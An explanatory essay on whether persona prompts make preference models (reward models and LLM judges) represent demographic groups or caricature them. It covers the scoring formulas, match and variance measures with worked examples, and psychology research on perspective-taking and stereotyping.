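# Why persona steering of preference models may produce caricature instead of representation

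## What does it mean to steer a preference model with a persona?

A preference model ranks or scores an AI system's responses as people would. Developers use preference models to train and compare chatbots because human raters are slow and expensive. People disagree about what makes a good response, so a preference model always reproduces somebody's preferences, and researchers have looked for ways to control whose. The simplest way is to add a sentence or two to the model's input describing a person or a member of a group (a woman, say, or a Republican, or someone over 65) and have the model score responses as that person would. The added text is called a persona prompt, and the change it makes in the model's preferences is called steering. This kind of steering does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. It is still unclear whether the steered scores match what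 members of the group really prefer or only a stereotype of them.

Preference models come in two kinds, reward models and model judges, and a persona prompt enters each of them differently.

### How a reward model learns from choices

Nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from a chatbot's response, so developers collect human choices and use them as a proxy, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The usual procedure, described in *Generative Reward Models* (2024), starts with a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. A base model can continue almost any document plausibly but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Developers train it further on prompts paired with suitable responses to produce an instruction-tuned model. They then turn that into a reward model by adding one small layer at the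 end of the network, so that it outputs a single number instead of the next word.

The number has to come from somewhere, and raters do not supply it. In the standard set-up, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one (some projects also allow a tie). The link between these choices and a score is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

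$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r$ is the score the reward model gives each response, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the first. If the scores are 2 and 1, then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, so the probability is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, and equal scores always give 50%.

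For each pair, the training program computes the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice, then adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise that probability. It does this by minimizing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the first response and 1.31 if the rater chose the second, so a choice that the scores made unlikely changes the parameters more. After enough pairs, the reward model can score responses that no rater has seen. Developers then use those scores to train a chatbot to produce high-scoring responses more often, and call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback. A skew in the reward model's scores can pass into the chatbot.

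### How a model judge differs

A model judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to rate or compare texts. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judges, which developers prompt to emulate human preferences, from reward models, which they fine-tune on labeled examples of those preferences. Lambert reproduces a typical judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chatbot test. It tells the model to act as "an impartial judge", to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to disregard the two responses' length and order. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a letter that indicates the better assistant or a tie. With a different prompt, the same model can rate a single text on a scale, for example from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive".

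An LLM judge gets all its instructions in a prompt, so a developer can easily add a persona by telling it to judge as a retired teacher or a young Black woman instead of as an impartial judge. A reward model has no separate place for scoring instructions. The developer puts the persona prompt before the user's question, and the model processes it as part of the prompt that the response is supposed to answer. Only tests can show whether this affects the scores as intended.

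### Reading an answer distribution from a model

To compare a model with a group of people, researchers need the same kind of measurement from both. For people, it is the answer distribution, the share of the group that chooses each possible answer to a question. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses Pew Research Center polls, which record each respondent's answers along with age, party, religion and other traits. Counting only Democrats, or only respondents over 65, gives that group's distribution, and the pollsters' weights correct for people the sample under-counts.

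A reward model gives out scores, not shares, so the distribution takes an extra step. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, shows the model a survey question with its list of choices and one of the choices filled in as the answer, and records the score. One of the questions concerns the forecast that ethnic and racial minorities will together form a majority of the US population by 2050, with five answers that run from "a very good thing" to "a very bad thing" and include "neither". The procedure is repeated for every answer, which here yields five scores. A function named softmax then turns the scores into percentages:

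$$P(\text{answer } a \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,a)}}{\sum_{c} e^{r(q,c)}}$$

where $q$ is the question and the sum runs over all the choices $c$. If the five scores were 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, the shares would come to 59%, 22%, 8%, 8% and 3%. With only two choices, softmax reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

The ranking of the answers is firmer evidence than the exact percentages, which depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling all five scores would raise the top answer from 59% to 85% without changing the order. Training fixes the size of the gaps between scores for the kind of responses that raters compared, mostly paragraphs of chatbot text, and the same scale may not suit a five-word survey answer.

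With a judge, the distribution comes from the language model's predictions. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a single character) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, use these probabilities to read a judge's ratings. Their prompt contains a question, a text and five options lettered A to E, and it ends just after the opening bracket of the answer, so the next token should be one of the letters. They take the probabilities of the five letters and rescale them to add up to 100%. For example, if A had a probability of 30%, B 10%, C and D 5% each and E 0%, with the remaining 50% on tokens that are not answers, the rescaled distribution would be 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 0%.

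Reading the probabilities of the answer letters takes only one run of the model, whereas sampling written answers would mean repeating the question many times. For one profane Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies, a judge built on the Llama 70B model with no persona put 52% on D, the second most offensive rating, 40% on C and 7% on B. Occhipinti and colleagues acknowledge that the letter probabilities can differ from the answer the model would give if it wrote its response out in full. Santurkar and colleagues, who also read opinions from letter probabilities, measured the option of refusing to answer separately because a refusal has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

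The method works on both base and instruction-tuned models, and comparing the two can show what the later training changed. The prompt format has to suit the type of model. Occhipinti and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models the prompt as a chat whose last turn is unfinished, and gave base models the same words as a plain document to continue.

### Three forms of persona prompt

Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of telling a model which group to represent, and Elle applied them to reward models. Elle used the following wording for someone over 65.

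| Form | Text placed before the survey question |
|---|---|
| Short self-description | "My current age is 65+." |
| Instruction to answer as a group member | "Answer the following question as if you were in the 65+ age group." |
| Question with its answer | "What is your current age group? 65+." |

The full version of the self-description starts with a line introducing the description. The question-and-answer form imitates a survey in which the respondent has just answered one question and is moving on to the next. The instruction is the only one of the three that openly asks the model to impersonate someone, so one might expect it to suit an instruction-tuned model better than a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Occhipinti and colleagues use a second-person variant, a line headed "Your Profile" that can state, for instance, that "you" are White and between 35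 and 39 years old.

All these forms supply only a group label, meaning a demographic description with no information about what people in the group think. The researcher measures the answer distribution with and without the label, and the difference is the effect of steering. To see whether steering improved the answers, the researcher compares both distributions with the group's real answers, usually with a match score, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely two distributions agree.

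### Why people want steering

Much of the demand arises because pooling everyone's choices can hide disagreement. The score $r(x,y)$ in the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the rater. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use an example with two groups of equal size for a related point. In one group 80% of people prefer option A to option B, and in the other only 20% do. In the pooled data A wins half the time, so the best-fitting reward model gives A and B equal scores, just as it would if every rater were indifferent.

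Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that fitting a model to the "average" preference treats human variation as noise when it is information. They distinguish three kinds of pluralism, which can be illustrated with a question invented by Wu and Bodhwani about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model with Overton pluralism (after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion) would lay out all the reasonable positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep things as they are. A model with distributional pluralism would give each position as often as the population does, perhaps 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model with steerable pluralism would take whichever perspective the user specifies, such as that of someone who puts access for people with limited mobility first, and answer faithfully from it. In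 the formal definition of steerable pluralism, a model $M$ receives a question $x$ and an attribute $a$, which may be a value, a school of thought or a population, and its response must be consistent with $a$ or follow from it.

Steering a preference model with a persona is attractive partly because it costs less than training separate models. To serve forty groups, a developer could recruit raters from each and train forty reward models, or write forty short prompts for one steerable model. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* that prompting is also open to ordinary users, most of whom lack the computing power and access to a model's parameters that retraining requires.

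Researchers define successful steering differently. Miehling and colleagues define steerability by how far prompts can shift a model's behavior from its starting point. Wu and Bodhwani require fidelity to the specified perspective, which a change in the output does not establish. A model whose scores change greatly when the prompt includes the word "Republican" is highly steerable by the first definition, but it may fail the second if real Republicans differ only a little from everyone else. Anyone who wants the model to stand in for a group needs it to meet the second definition.

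### A group is not one of its members

Steering to a group raises a problem that steering to a value such as "honesty above all" does not, because the group's members disagree with each other. Sorensen and colleagues note that a specific ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while a population allows several. They also warn that defining attributes broadly risks stereotyping people or flattening their views by showing less disagreement within a group than there is. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) adds that preferences also vary within individuals.

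The Reddit comment from the judging example shows how much ratings can vary among people who share a label. Of the four women who rated it, two chose "not offensive at all" and one chose "very offensive", the two ends of the scale, while the fourth chose the middle. Four people are far too few to establish what women in general think of the comment, but their disagreement shows that a judge can't represent women's views with a single rating. It can instead reproduce the distribution of ratings.

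Persona prompts blur the distinction between an individual and a group, because they nearly always describe one person ("you are a woman") while researchers check the result against many. The two readings are compatible, because if 80% of a group prefers response A, then 80% is also a sensible degree of confidence that an unknown member prefers A, given only the label. But if a developer keeps only the top answer and serves A to everyone in the group, the system will be wrong for one member in five, however accurate the underlying distribution is. For this reason Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization, which aims to predict what a particular user wants, as a separate task from representing a group, and success at either doesn't imply success at the other. They regard demographic labels as a defensible way to define the population a model should match, but a poor basis for assuming that its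 members share one viewpoint.

### The human parallel

People attempt something similar when they imagine another person's thoughts or situation without new information from that person, which psychologists call perspective-taking. A model whose persona prompt contains only a group label is in much the same position, because anything it adds to the label must come from associations it already has. Experiments on people can therefore suggest where models might go wrong, but only tests on models can show whether they do.

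## How can caricature be told apart from representation?

A steered model represents a group if its answers have the same distribution as the group's own. It caricatures the group if its answers exaggerate or invent the group's distinctive traits, or make those traits uniform across members. To tell which has happened, a researcher needs the group's real answers and has to check whether the persona prompt moves the model's answers in the direction the group really differs, whether it moves them by the right amount, and whether the resulting answers vary as much as the members' own. A model can get one of these right and the others wrong, but several popular measures combine all three into a single number.

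### The match score

A common starting point is earth mover's distance. Picture each answer distribution as a heap of earth spread over the options. The distance is the least work that turns one heap into the other, counting how much earth moves and how many options it moves across. For $K$ ordered options it is

$$\text{EMD} = |P_1 - Q_1| + |P_2 - Q_2| + \dots + |P_{K-1} - Q_{K-1}|$$

where $P_k$ is the share of the model's answers at or below option $k$ and $Q_k$ is the same share for the group. The largest possible value is $K-1$, which occurs when one distribution sits entirely on the lowest option and the other entirely on the highest. Occhipinti and colleagues, following Santurkar and colleagues, use this maximum to turn the distance into a match score:

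$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{K-1}$$

The match score depends on the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a group rates a comment "not offensive at all" on a five-point scale. A model that puts all its probability on the next rating up has a match score of 0.75, and one that puts it all on "very offensive" has a score of 0. A measure that treats the ratings as unordered categories would give both models the same score.

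The profane Reddit comment from the judging example makes a good test case, because four men rated it as well as the four women.

| | A (not offensive at all) | B | C | D | E (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The shares at or below A, B, C and D are 0%, 50%, 100% and 100% for the men and 50%, 50%, 75% and 75% for the women. The differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to an EMD of 1, so the match score between the men and the women is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. Yet if A to E are scored 1 to 5, both groups have a mean rating of 2.5, so anyone who compared only the averages would conclude that the men and women agreed.

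### Why a good score can hide a caricature

A match score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model with no information about the group would score. In this example, a judge that put 20% on every rating would score 0.85 against the women, only because their ratings are scattered. Occhipinti and colleagues warn that a spread-out prediction tends to score better against a spread-out group even when it fits the group no better. They therefore also check how often the model's top answer is the group's most common one, a measure that does not depend on spread.

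They assess a persona prompt by how much it changes the score. With no persona, their Llama 70B judge scores about 0.64 on the Reddit comment when compared with the women. With a "woman" persona, it scores about 0.67, so by this measure the persona helped a little.

The persona does much worse on the other checks. Without it, the judge's mean rating was 3.47, about one point above the women's mean of 2.5. The persona lowered the judge's mean by more than two points, to 1.2. It also put 84% of the judge's probability on "not offensive at all", which left a standard deviation of about 0.5 rating points, compared with about 1.7 for the real women. With a "man" persona, the judge's mean was 2.45, which is 1.25 points higher, although the real men and women gave the comment the same average rating. Eight raters are far too few to show that the judge is at fault, but the case illustrates how a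 persona can overshoot a group's mean, understate the variation within the group and create a false difference between groups while its match score goes up.

Whether a shift is in the right direction also depends on the baseline. The "woman" persona moved the judge the right way from its unsteered position, but women's mean did not differ from men's. An unsteered model may already be close to one group and far from another, so a shift that is correct for the model can be poor evidence of how the groups differ. The difference between groups needs to be checked separately.

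A second problem is that most groups do not differ much. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, showed why this matters by altering real survey answers instead of simulating them with a model. They took answers to six World Values Survey questions from six countries, averaged the countries' distributions for each question, and moved every country toward or away from that average by a chosen amount. They measured the resulting error with Jensen-Shannon divergence, another standard distance between distributions. Moving every country all the way to the average, so that Kenyans and Germans had identical answer distributions, produced an error only 9.3% as large as the median error of real language models simulating the same survey. On a personality test with three countries, the figure was 2.3%. A simulator could therefore erase national differences and still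 fit each country far better than a typical model does.

When Chae and colleagues instead enlarged each country's deviation from the average by half, the divergence between countries rose to between 231% and 254% of its real level, but error again increased little, by at most 3.9% of the typical model error.

One remedy is to work out how well the whole population's answers match the group's. If that score is 0.97 and the steered model scores 0.95, using the population's answers without a persona would have matched the group better. Chae and colleagues propose another remedy, measuring the differences between groups directly. They divide the countries' average divergence from the all-country average in the model's output by the same quantity in the human data, so 100% means the model has preserved the overall amount of difference. They call results below 100% "flattening", but the word is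 more useful if it is kept for lost disagreement within a group, which is a separate error from lost difference between groups. They acknowledge that if two countries swapped places, the ratio could stay at 100% even though the pattern of differences was backwards.

### A theory of exaggeration

To say that a model moves too far, it helps to have an account of what exaggeration is. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, offer one for human beliefs, building on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their account, people asked about a group think first of the traits that distinguish it from some other group, and give those traits too much weight. A trait is distinctive, or "representative" in their terminology, when this ratio is high:

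$$\frac{P(\text{trait} \mid \text{group})}{P(\text{trait} \mid \text{other group})}$$

The trait can still be rare. Bordalo and colleagues illustrate this with the stereotype that people in Florida are elderly, using figures from the 2010 census. The last column below shows the believed shares under one version of their model, which multiplies each real share by a power of the ratio and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The power of 3 is an invented value, chosen to make the effect easy to see.

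| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share in Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 15.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 23.5% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 25.5% |
| 65+ | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 36.0% |

People over 65 are the smallest of the four age groups in Florida, but the stereotype makes them the largest. Florida's population is older than that of the country as a whole, so the stereotype exaggerates a real difference, which psychologists call a "kernel of truth".

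The ratio compares two groups, so a group's stereotype should change when the comparison group does. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by showing 301 participants 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, beside 25 cartoon boys. Some participants saw boys with the same mix of colors. Others saw boys in purple and blue, which made green distinctive of the girls. In the first condition, 35% wrongly said that more of the girls wore green, compared with 46% in the second. The effect varied a good deal across their other experiments of this type, but the pooled results were in the same direction.

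A persona prompt usually names one group but no comparison group. "Republican" might contrast with Democrats or with everyone else, so a researcher who wants to measure exaggeration has to choose one comparison and use it throughout.

For groups that are fairly similar, the theory reduces to a simple approximation:

$$\text{believed mean} = (1+g) \times \text{own mean} - g \times \text{other group's mean}$$

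Here $g$ measures exaggeration. If $g$ is 0, the belief is accurate, and if it is positive, the belief moves away from the other group. Applying the formula to both groups and subtracting gives a believed gap of $1+2g$ times the real one. If $g$ is between −0.5 and 0, the believed gap is too small, and if it is below −0.5, the gap is reversed.

Bordalo and colleagues checked this against surveys of American liberals and conservatives, who gave their own positions and estimated those of each side. The believed gap was larger than the real gap in 109 of 111 comparisons, by an average of 0.62 points on six- or seven-point scales. One weakness is that some of the estimates were of the Democratic and Republican parties' positions, and a party's platform may well be more extreme than its supporters. The finding also may not extend to every kind of group, since Bordalo and colleagues note that evidence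 of exaggeration is stronger for age and politics than for race and gender, where many studies have found people's beliefs to be roughly accurate.

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models' estimates of party positions, so $g$ can be used to compare models and people on one scale. But $g$ works only where a real gap exists. For the Reddit comment, the real means were equal, and no value of $g$ can turn a gap of zero into one of 1.25 points. When the real gap is tiny, $g$ becomes huge and unstable, so researchers should report the gaps alongside it.

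The formula also concerns only the means. If one group has more people at both extremes than another, the theory predicts that observers will overstate its variety. In other cases, they can understate it. Exaggeration and flattening therefore need separate measurements.

### Why one number cannot separate exaggeration from flattening

In an invented example, two groups of equal size answer a question on a five-point scale. Their real means are 3.4 and 3.0, and each group has a standard deviation of 1.0. A model with persona prompts gives means of 3.8 and 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each group. For the first group, the formula is $3.8 = (1+g) \times 3.4 - g \times 3.0$, so $g = 1$, and the second group gives the same value. The model has tripled the gap between the means, from 0.4 to 1.2, and halved the spread within each group.

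Some researchers summarize this kind of result with the share of variance explained by group, which statisticians write as $\eta^2$. It runs from 0, when knowing someone's group tells you nothing about their answer, to 1, when it tells you everything:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

In the real data, each group mean lies 0.2 from the overall mean of 3.2, so the variance between groups is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The variance within groups is $1.0^2 = 1$, so the between-group share of the total variance is $0.04/1.04$, or about 4%. In the model's answers, the variance is $0.6^2 = 0.36$ between groups and $0.5^2 = 0.25$ within them, so the share is $0.36/0.61$, or 59%.

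That looks like a measure of exaggeration, but the same calculation for some other imaginary models shows the trouble.

| Answers | Gap between means | Standard deviation within groups | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4% |
| Wider gap, real spread | 1.2 | 1.0 | 26% |
| Real gap, half the spread | 0.4 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Wider gap, half the spread | 1.2 | 0.5 | 59% |
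| Real gap, one-sixth of the spread | 0.4 | 0.167 | 59% |
| Half the gap, half the spread | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4% |

A wider gap and a narrower spread both raise the share. Two models reach 59%, and one of them has the group means exactly right. The model in the last row has the correct share only because its two errors cancel out.

This affects how to read the stereotyping index that Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) use in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. The index is the model's share of explained variation minus the human share. Their most striking example is Americans' confidence in banks, where political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real people's answers and up to about 67% in the models'. They conclude that models overstate differences between groups instead of washing them out. The index alone can't establish that, since a model could halve every real gap and still score high if it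 made each group nearly unanimous. Their separate measurements of the gaps between groups are better evidence.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the two errors separately. Their variance ratio divides the standard deviation of the model's answers within a group by that of real people's answers. A second ratio does the same for the distance between groups. In the invented case, the ratios are 0.5 and 3, which show that the model halved the variation within groups and tripled the distance between them. The 59% figure shows neither. The ratios still need to be paired with a check on direction, because the distance between groups does not show which way they differ.

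The spread of answers also depends on how the researcher asks the question. A model that always gives a group's most likely answer will show no disagreement within the group, even if its underlying probabilities are accurate. Chen and colleagues asked four models for single answers and for a full set of percentages. On the US survey, every model's percentages came much closer to the real overall distribution than its single answers did. Some apparent flattening may therefore come from the question format.

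A model can match the human distribution of answers on every question and still miss how the answers are related. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) point out that a model might get the support for each of two policies right but miss that support for one usually goes with opposition to the other. They compared the correlations between answers to 193 World Values Survey questions in human and simulated data. A model fine-tuned on text from particular groups matched the separate answer distributions better than persona prompts did, while persona prompts did slightly better on the correlations. Neither came close to the human pattern. The correlations were calculated across the average answers of ten groups, so they test whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, but not whether the simulated individuals hold believable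 combinations of views.

### Measuring caricature in free text

All these measures need multiple-choice answers and survey data to compare them with. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) measures caricature in written responses, where neither may exist. It starts from an older definition of a caricature in drawing as a picture that exaggerates features of its subject in a way that makes the subject easier to recognize. A completely distorted picture is not a caricature, because nobody could tell whom it depicts. The measure therefore has two parts.

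Individuation measures whether the persona changes the text at all. GPT-4 wrote 100 comments on a topic as, for example, a nonbinary person, and another 100 as "a person". A classifier was trained on most of the comments and tested on the rest. If it did no better than chance at telling the two sets apart, there was no caricature to look for.

To measure exaggeration, they generated two more sets of text, one with the persona and no topic and one with the topic and no persona, and found the words that distinguished them. They used those words to place the original comments on a scale from 0, where the comments resemble anyone's comments on the topic, to 1, where they resemble what the model writes for the persona when there is no topic. When the topic was computers and electronics, GPT-4's comments for a nonbinary person focused on identity issues, while those for "a person" were about computers.

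The classifier could tell every persona from the default more often than chance. In simulated interviews, its average accuracy was above 95% for all 15 personas, so their individuation scores differed little. Exaggeration varied more. In online forum comments, it was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas and low for men and women. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are best treated as historical, but the method still applies to newer models.

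The caricature score's main limitation is that it involves no real people. The "identity" end of the line is the model's portrayal of the group, and the "topic" end is its portrayal of a default person, which may itself lean toward some groups. A high score shows that the text reflects the persona at the expense of the topic, but not that real members of the group would have written something else, since on some topics their identity may strongly affect what they would say. Nor does a low score guarantee accurate representation. Cheng and colleagues found that the "woman" persona had low caricature scores, even though GPT-4's "woman", given no topic, wrote happily about her new vacuum cleaner.

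### Can a stereotype be true on average and still misrepresent a group?

Some stereotypes are fairly accurate, such as Bordalo and colleagues' examples of tall Dutch people and blond Swedes. In their theory, stereotypes are most reliable when two groups are very different, because the most distinctive trait then tends to be the most common one too. They are least reliable for similar groups, as the Florida figures show. A model therefore shouldn't avoid caricature by ignoring differences between groups. Giving Swedes the same hair color as everyone else would misrepresent them too. Cheng and colleagues say they aim to capture relevant differences, not erase them.

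Some decisions depend only on the average, so an accurate average can be enough. For example, a developer who wants to know which of two chatbot styles people over 65 rate higher on average can use simulated raters whose mean ratings are accurate, even if they disagree with each other less than real people do.

The case is weaker when the model's output stands for individual members of the groups. One model in the table of imaginary models had the real gap of 0.4 but a standard deviation of only 0.167, so it is right about the group averages. If answers follow a bell curve and one real person is picked at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group gives the higher answer about 61% of the time. Among the simulated people this happens 96% of the time, the same rate as in the model that tripled the gap. Both models would therefore be equally misleading about how two individuals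 compare, although only the one that tripled the gap is wrong about the averages.

Preference models are especially prone to this error when a developer keeps only a group's top answer, which leaves out every member who disagrees. An average can hide just as much. In the Reddit comment example, the four women's ratings averaged 2.5, though none of them chose B. A judge that split its ratings evenly between B and C, as the four men did, would match that average exactly.

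## Does imagining another person's viewpoint reduce stereotyping or increase it?

Imagining another person's viewpoint can either reduce stereotyping or increase it. In the best-known early experiments, people who imagined an old man's day from his point of view later described him, and old people in general, in less stereotyped terms. Later experiments found that the same exercise increased stereotyping when the man already seemed to fit the stereotype. People who imagine being someone else also seem to adopt some of that person's stereotypical behavior, which is closer to what a model is told to do in a persona prompt.

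### Imagining a day in an old man's life

Much of the later research builds on three experiments that Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000) describe in *Perspective-Taking*. In the first, 37 undergraduates looked at a photograph of an older man sitting near a newspaper stand and wrote for about five minutes about a typical day in his life. A third got no further instructions. The researchers asked another third to avoid thinking about him in stereotypes, a strategy called suppression. They told the rest to write "as if you were that person", looking at the world through his eyes. Two raters scored the essays from 1 to 9 for how stereotypical and how positive they were.

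After about 15 minutes of arithmetic, the students took a word-recognition test. Strings of letters flashed on a screen, and the students pressed a key to show whether each one was an English word. Some were words that other students had rated as typical of elderly men, including "lonely", "stubborn" and "forgetful". The stereotype probably comes to mind easily for people who recognize such words unusually fast.

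| Instruction | Stereotypical content | Positive content | Time to recognize stereotypical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 5.2 | 510 ms |
| Avoid stereotypes | 5.4 | 5.8 | 451 ms |
| Imagine being him | 4.4 | 6.8 | 529 ms |

Both instructions made the essays less stereotypical, but the people told to suppress the stereotype then recognized stereotypical words faster than everyone else, because trying not to think of a stereotype requires checking for it. Perspective-taking didn't have this effect. It's less clear that perspective-taking made the stereotype come to mind less readily than no instruction did, because the significant result came from comparing the suppressors with the other two groups combined.

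The students then wrote about a second elderly man without instructions, and the difference in stereotypical content persisted. It disappeared in a last essay, about a young Black man. All the students' essays about him scored low for stereotyping, averaging 2.6, and students said they had been careful not to stereotype him. An experiment like this can detect a reduction in stereotyping only if people stereotype openly to begin with.

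### Why it might work

Galinsky and Moskowitz argue that people who imagine someone else's day draw on the person they know best, themselves, and apply their self-image to the other person, so they rely less on the stereotype. Psychologists use the term "self-other overlap" for the resulting similarity between how people see themselves and how they see the other person.

The second experiment tested this on 82 students, who first rated themselves on 90 traits from 1 to 7. They then wrote about the same old man under the same three instructions, spent about 15 minutes on unrelated questionnaires, and rated "the elderly" on the same 90 traits. The researchers presented the ratings as a separate study and never mentioned the man's age group during the essay task, so that students would not connect the two tasks.

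Five of the traits were part of the stereotype, including "weak", "dependent" and "dull". Students who had imagined being the man rated the elderly 3.99 on these on average, compared with 4.53 for students with no instructions and 4.35 for suppressors. On the other 85 traits, the average gap between students' ratings of the elderly and of themselves was 1.66 points for perspective-takers and 1.91 for students with no instructions. The gap was smaller for both negative and positive traits, so the perspective-takers were probably not just being polite. When the researchers adjusted for this gap, the instructions no longer had a significant effect on stereotyping, which fits their explanation.

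The adjustment suggests that overlap caused the reduction but can't prove it. Both measures come from the same questionnaire, and anything that made students see the elderly as more ordinary would have changed both.

A bigger limitation for representation is that the students came to see the elderly as more like themselves, and the experiment did not compare their views with how old people rate themselves. Perspective-taking would lower $g$, Bordalo and colleagues' measure of exaggeration, but it might not stop at zero, where the belief is accurate. A student who decides that 80-year-olds are just like undergraduates has stopped stereotyping them but still misrepresents them. Other experiments test whether imagining another viewpoint makes people more accurate.

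The third experiment used groups that had no existing stereotype. Forty students estimated the number of dots on a screen, and a computer told all of them that they tended to overestimate. Ten then wrote about a day in the life of an underestimator, ten recalled a time when they had underestimated something, ten wrote about what overestimators and underestimators have in common, and ten wrote nothing. Everyone rated both groups on ten good qualities, such as honesty and kindness, which gave each group a total score between 10 and 70.

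Students who wrote nothing rated their own group 52.8 and the other group 42.8, a gap of 10 points. The gap was only 0.8 points among those who had imagined being an underestimator, who rated their own group 47.8 and the other group 47.0. It was 4.4 points among those who wrote about similarities and 6.6 among those who recalled underestimating. Galinsky and Moskowitz conclude that perspective-taking works by raising people's opinion of the other group. These ratings only partly support that conclusion. Perspective-takers rated the other group 4.2 points higher than students who wrote nothing did, but they also rated their own group 5 points lower. Even when the researchers compared perspective-takers with all the other students together, the higher ratings of the other group were only of borderline significance. A second measure, in which students rated how favorable each quality was in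 members of each group, supports the conclusion better.

People have no stereotype of underestimators, so the students had little to draw on except the label and themselves, which may be why the result was so favorable. The label of a familiar group also brings a stereotype to mind.

### Is it just kindness?

Early experiments on perspective-taking used groups with negative stereotypes, so they could not show whether it reduces stereotyping in general or only makes people kinder. If it only made people kinder, it should weaken insulting stereotypes and strengthen flattering ones. When researchers later included positively stereotyped groups, perspective-taking reduced stereotyping of those groups too. It also made people's attitudes toward them less positive, apparently because the flattering stereotype had supported those attitudes. Self-other overlap again seemed to explain the reduction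 in stereotyping.

This is good evidence that kindness isn't the whole explanation, and it fits the idea that people replace the stereotype with something closer to their self-image. It also means that researchers need to measure attitudes and stereotypes separately, since a person can come to like a group less while stereotyping it less.

The self-image account predicts that the effect depends on how readily people connect themselves with strangers. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a version of this in *The cultural boundaries of perspective-taking*. They used the photograph-and-essay method with Americans and Singaporeans, and perspective-taking reduced stereotyping of the elderly only among the Americans. They attribute this to Americans' greater freedom to form new relationships and leave old ones, which gives them more reason to look for common ground with people they don't know.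 To separate this from other differences between the countries, they also manipulated people's sense of that freedom. Perspective-taking again went with less stereotyping only when people felt free to choose their relationships.

The cultural difference may be less certain than the four studies suggest. Wang and colleagues planned for 32 participants per condition. With four conditions of that size (two countries, with and without perspective-taking), an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a cultural difference only if the effect of perspective-taking differs between the countries by about one standard deviation. Differences that large are uncommon in this kind of research.

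### When the person seems to fit the stereotype

The man by the newspaper stand in the earlier research did nothing especially typical of old age. Skorinko and Sinclair (2013), in *Perspective taking can increase stereotyping*, suspected that this affected the results. In their first experiment, some participants took the perspective of an elderly person whose appearance was ambiguous, and others took that of one who clearly matched the stereotype. Compared with people who had not taken the person's perspective, perspective-takers stereotyped less when the person was ambiguous, as in the earlier research, but more when the person matched the stereotype.

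The comparison group responded to the same kind of person without taking their perspective. So even if it's reasonable to describe a stereotypical person in stereotypical terms, the person's appearance alone can't explain the increase. Imagining the person's viewpoint also contributed to it.

Skorinko and Sinclair propose that people construct another person's viewpoint from whatever comes to mind most easily. In their account, people draw mostly on themselves when the other person is hard to categorize. If the person seems typical of a group, they start from the group's stereotype, and imagining the person's life in detail elaborates it. Consistent with this, their second experiment suggested that people base perspective-taking on stereotypes when those stereotypes are highly salient.

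In an experiment from Skorinko's doctoral research, *Perspective Taking and Stereotyping* (2007), every participant saw the same ambiguous elderly man. Beforehand, a third of them saw words from the stereotype of old people, a third saw words related to the self, and a third saw negative words. Perspective-takers who had seen the stereotypical words stereotyped more. Since the man was the same for everyone, the difference must have come from what participants had in mind when they began to imagine him. The experiment also found preliminary evidence that perceived self-other overlap explained the differences.

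Two further experiments in the 2013 paper showed that negative information unrelated to the stereotype did not have a similar effect, so the increase in stereotyping does not come from simply thinking badly of the person. They also extended the findings from elderly people to overweight people.

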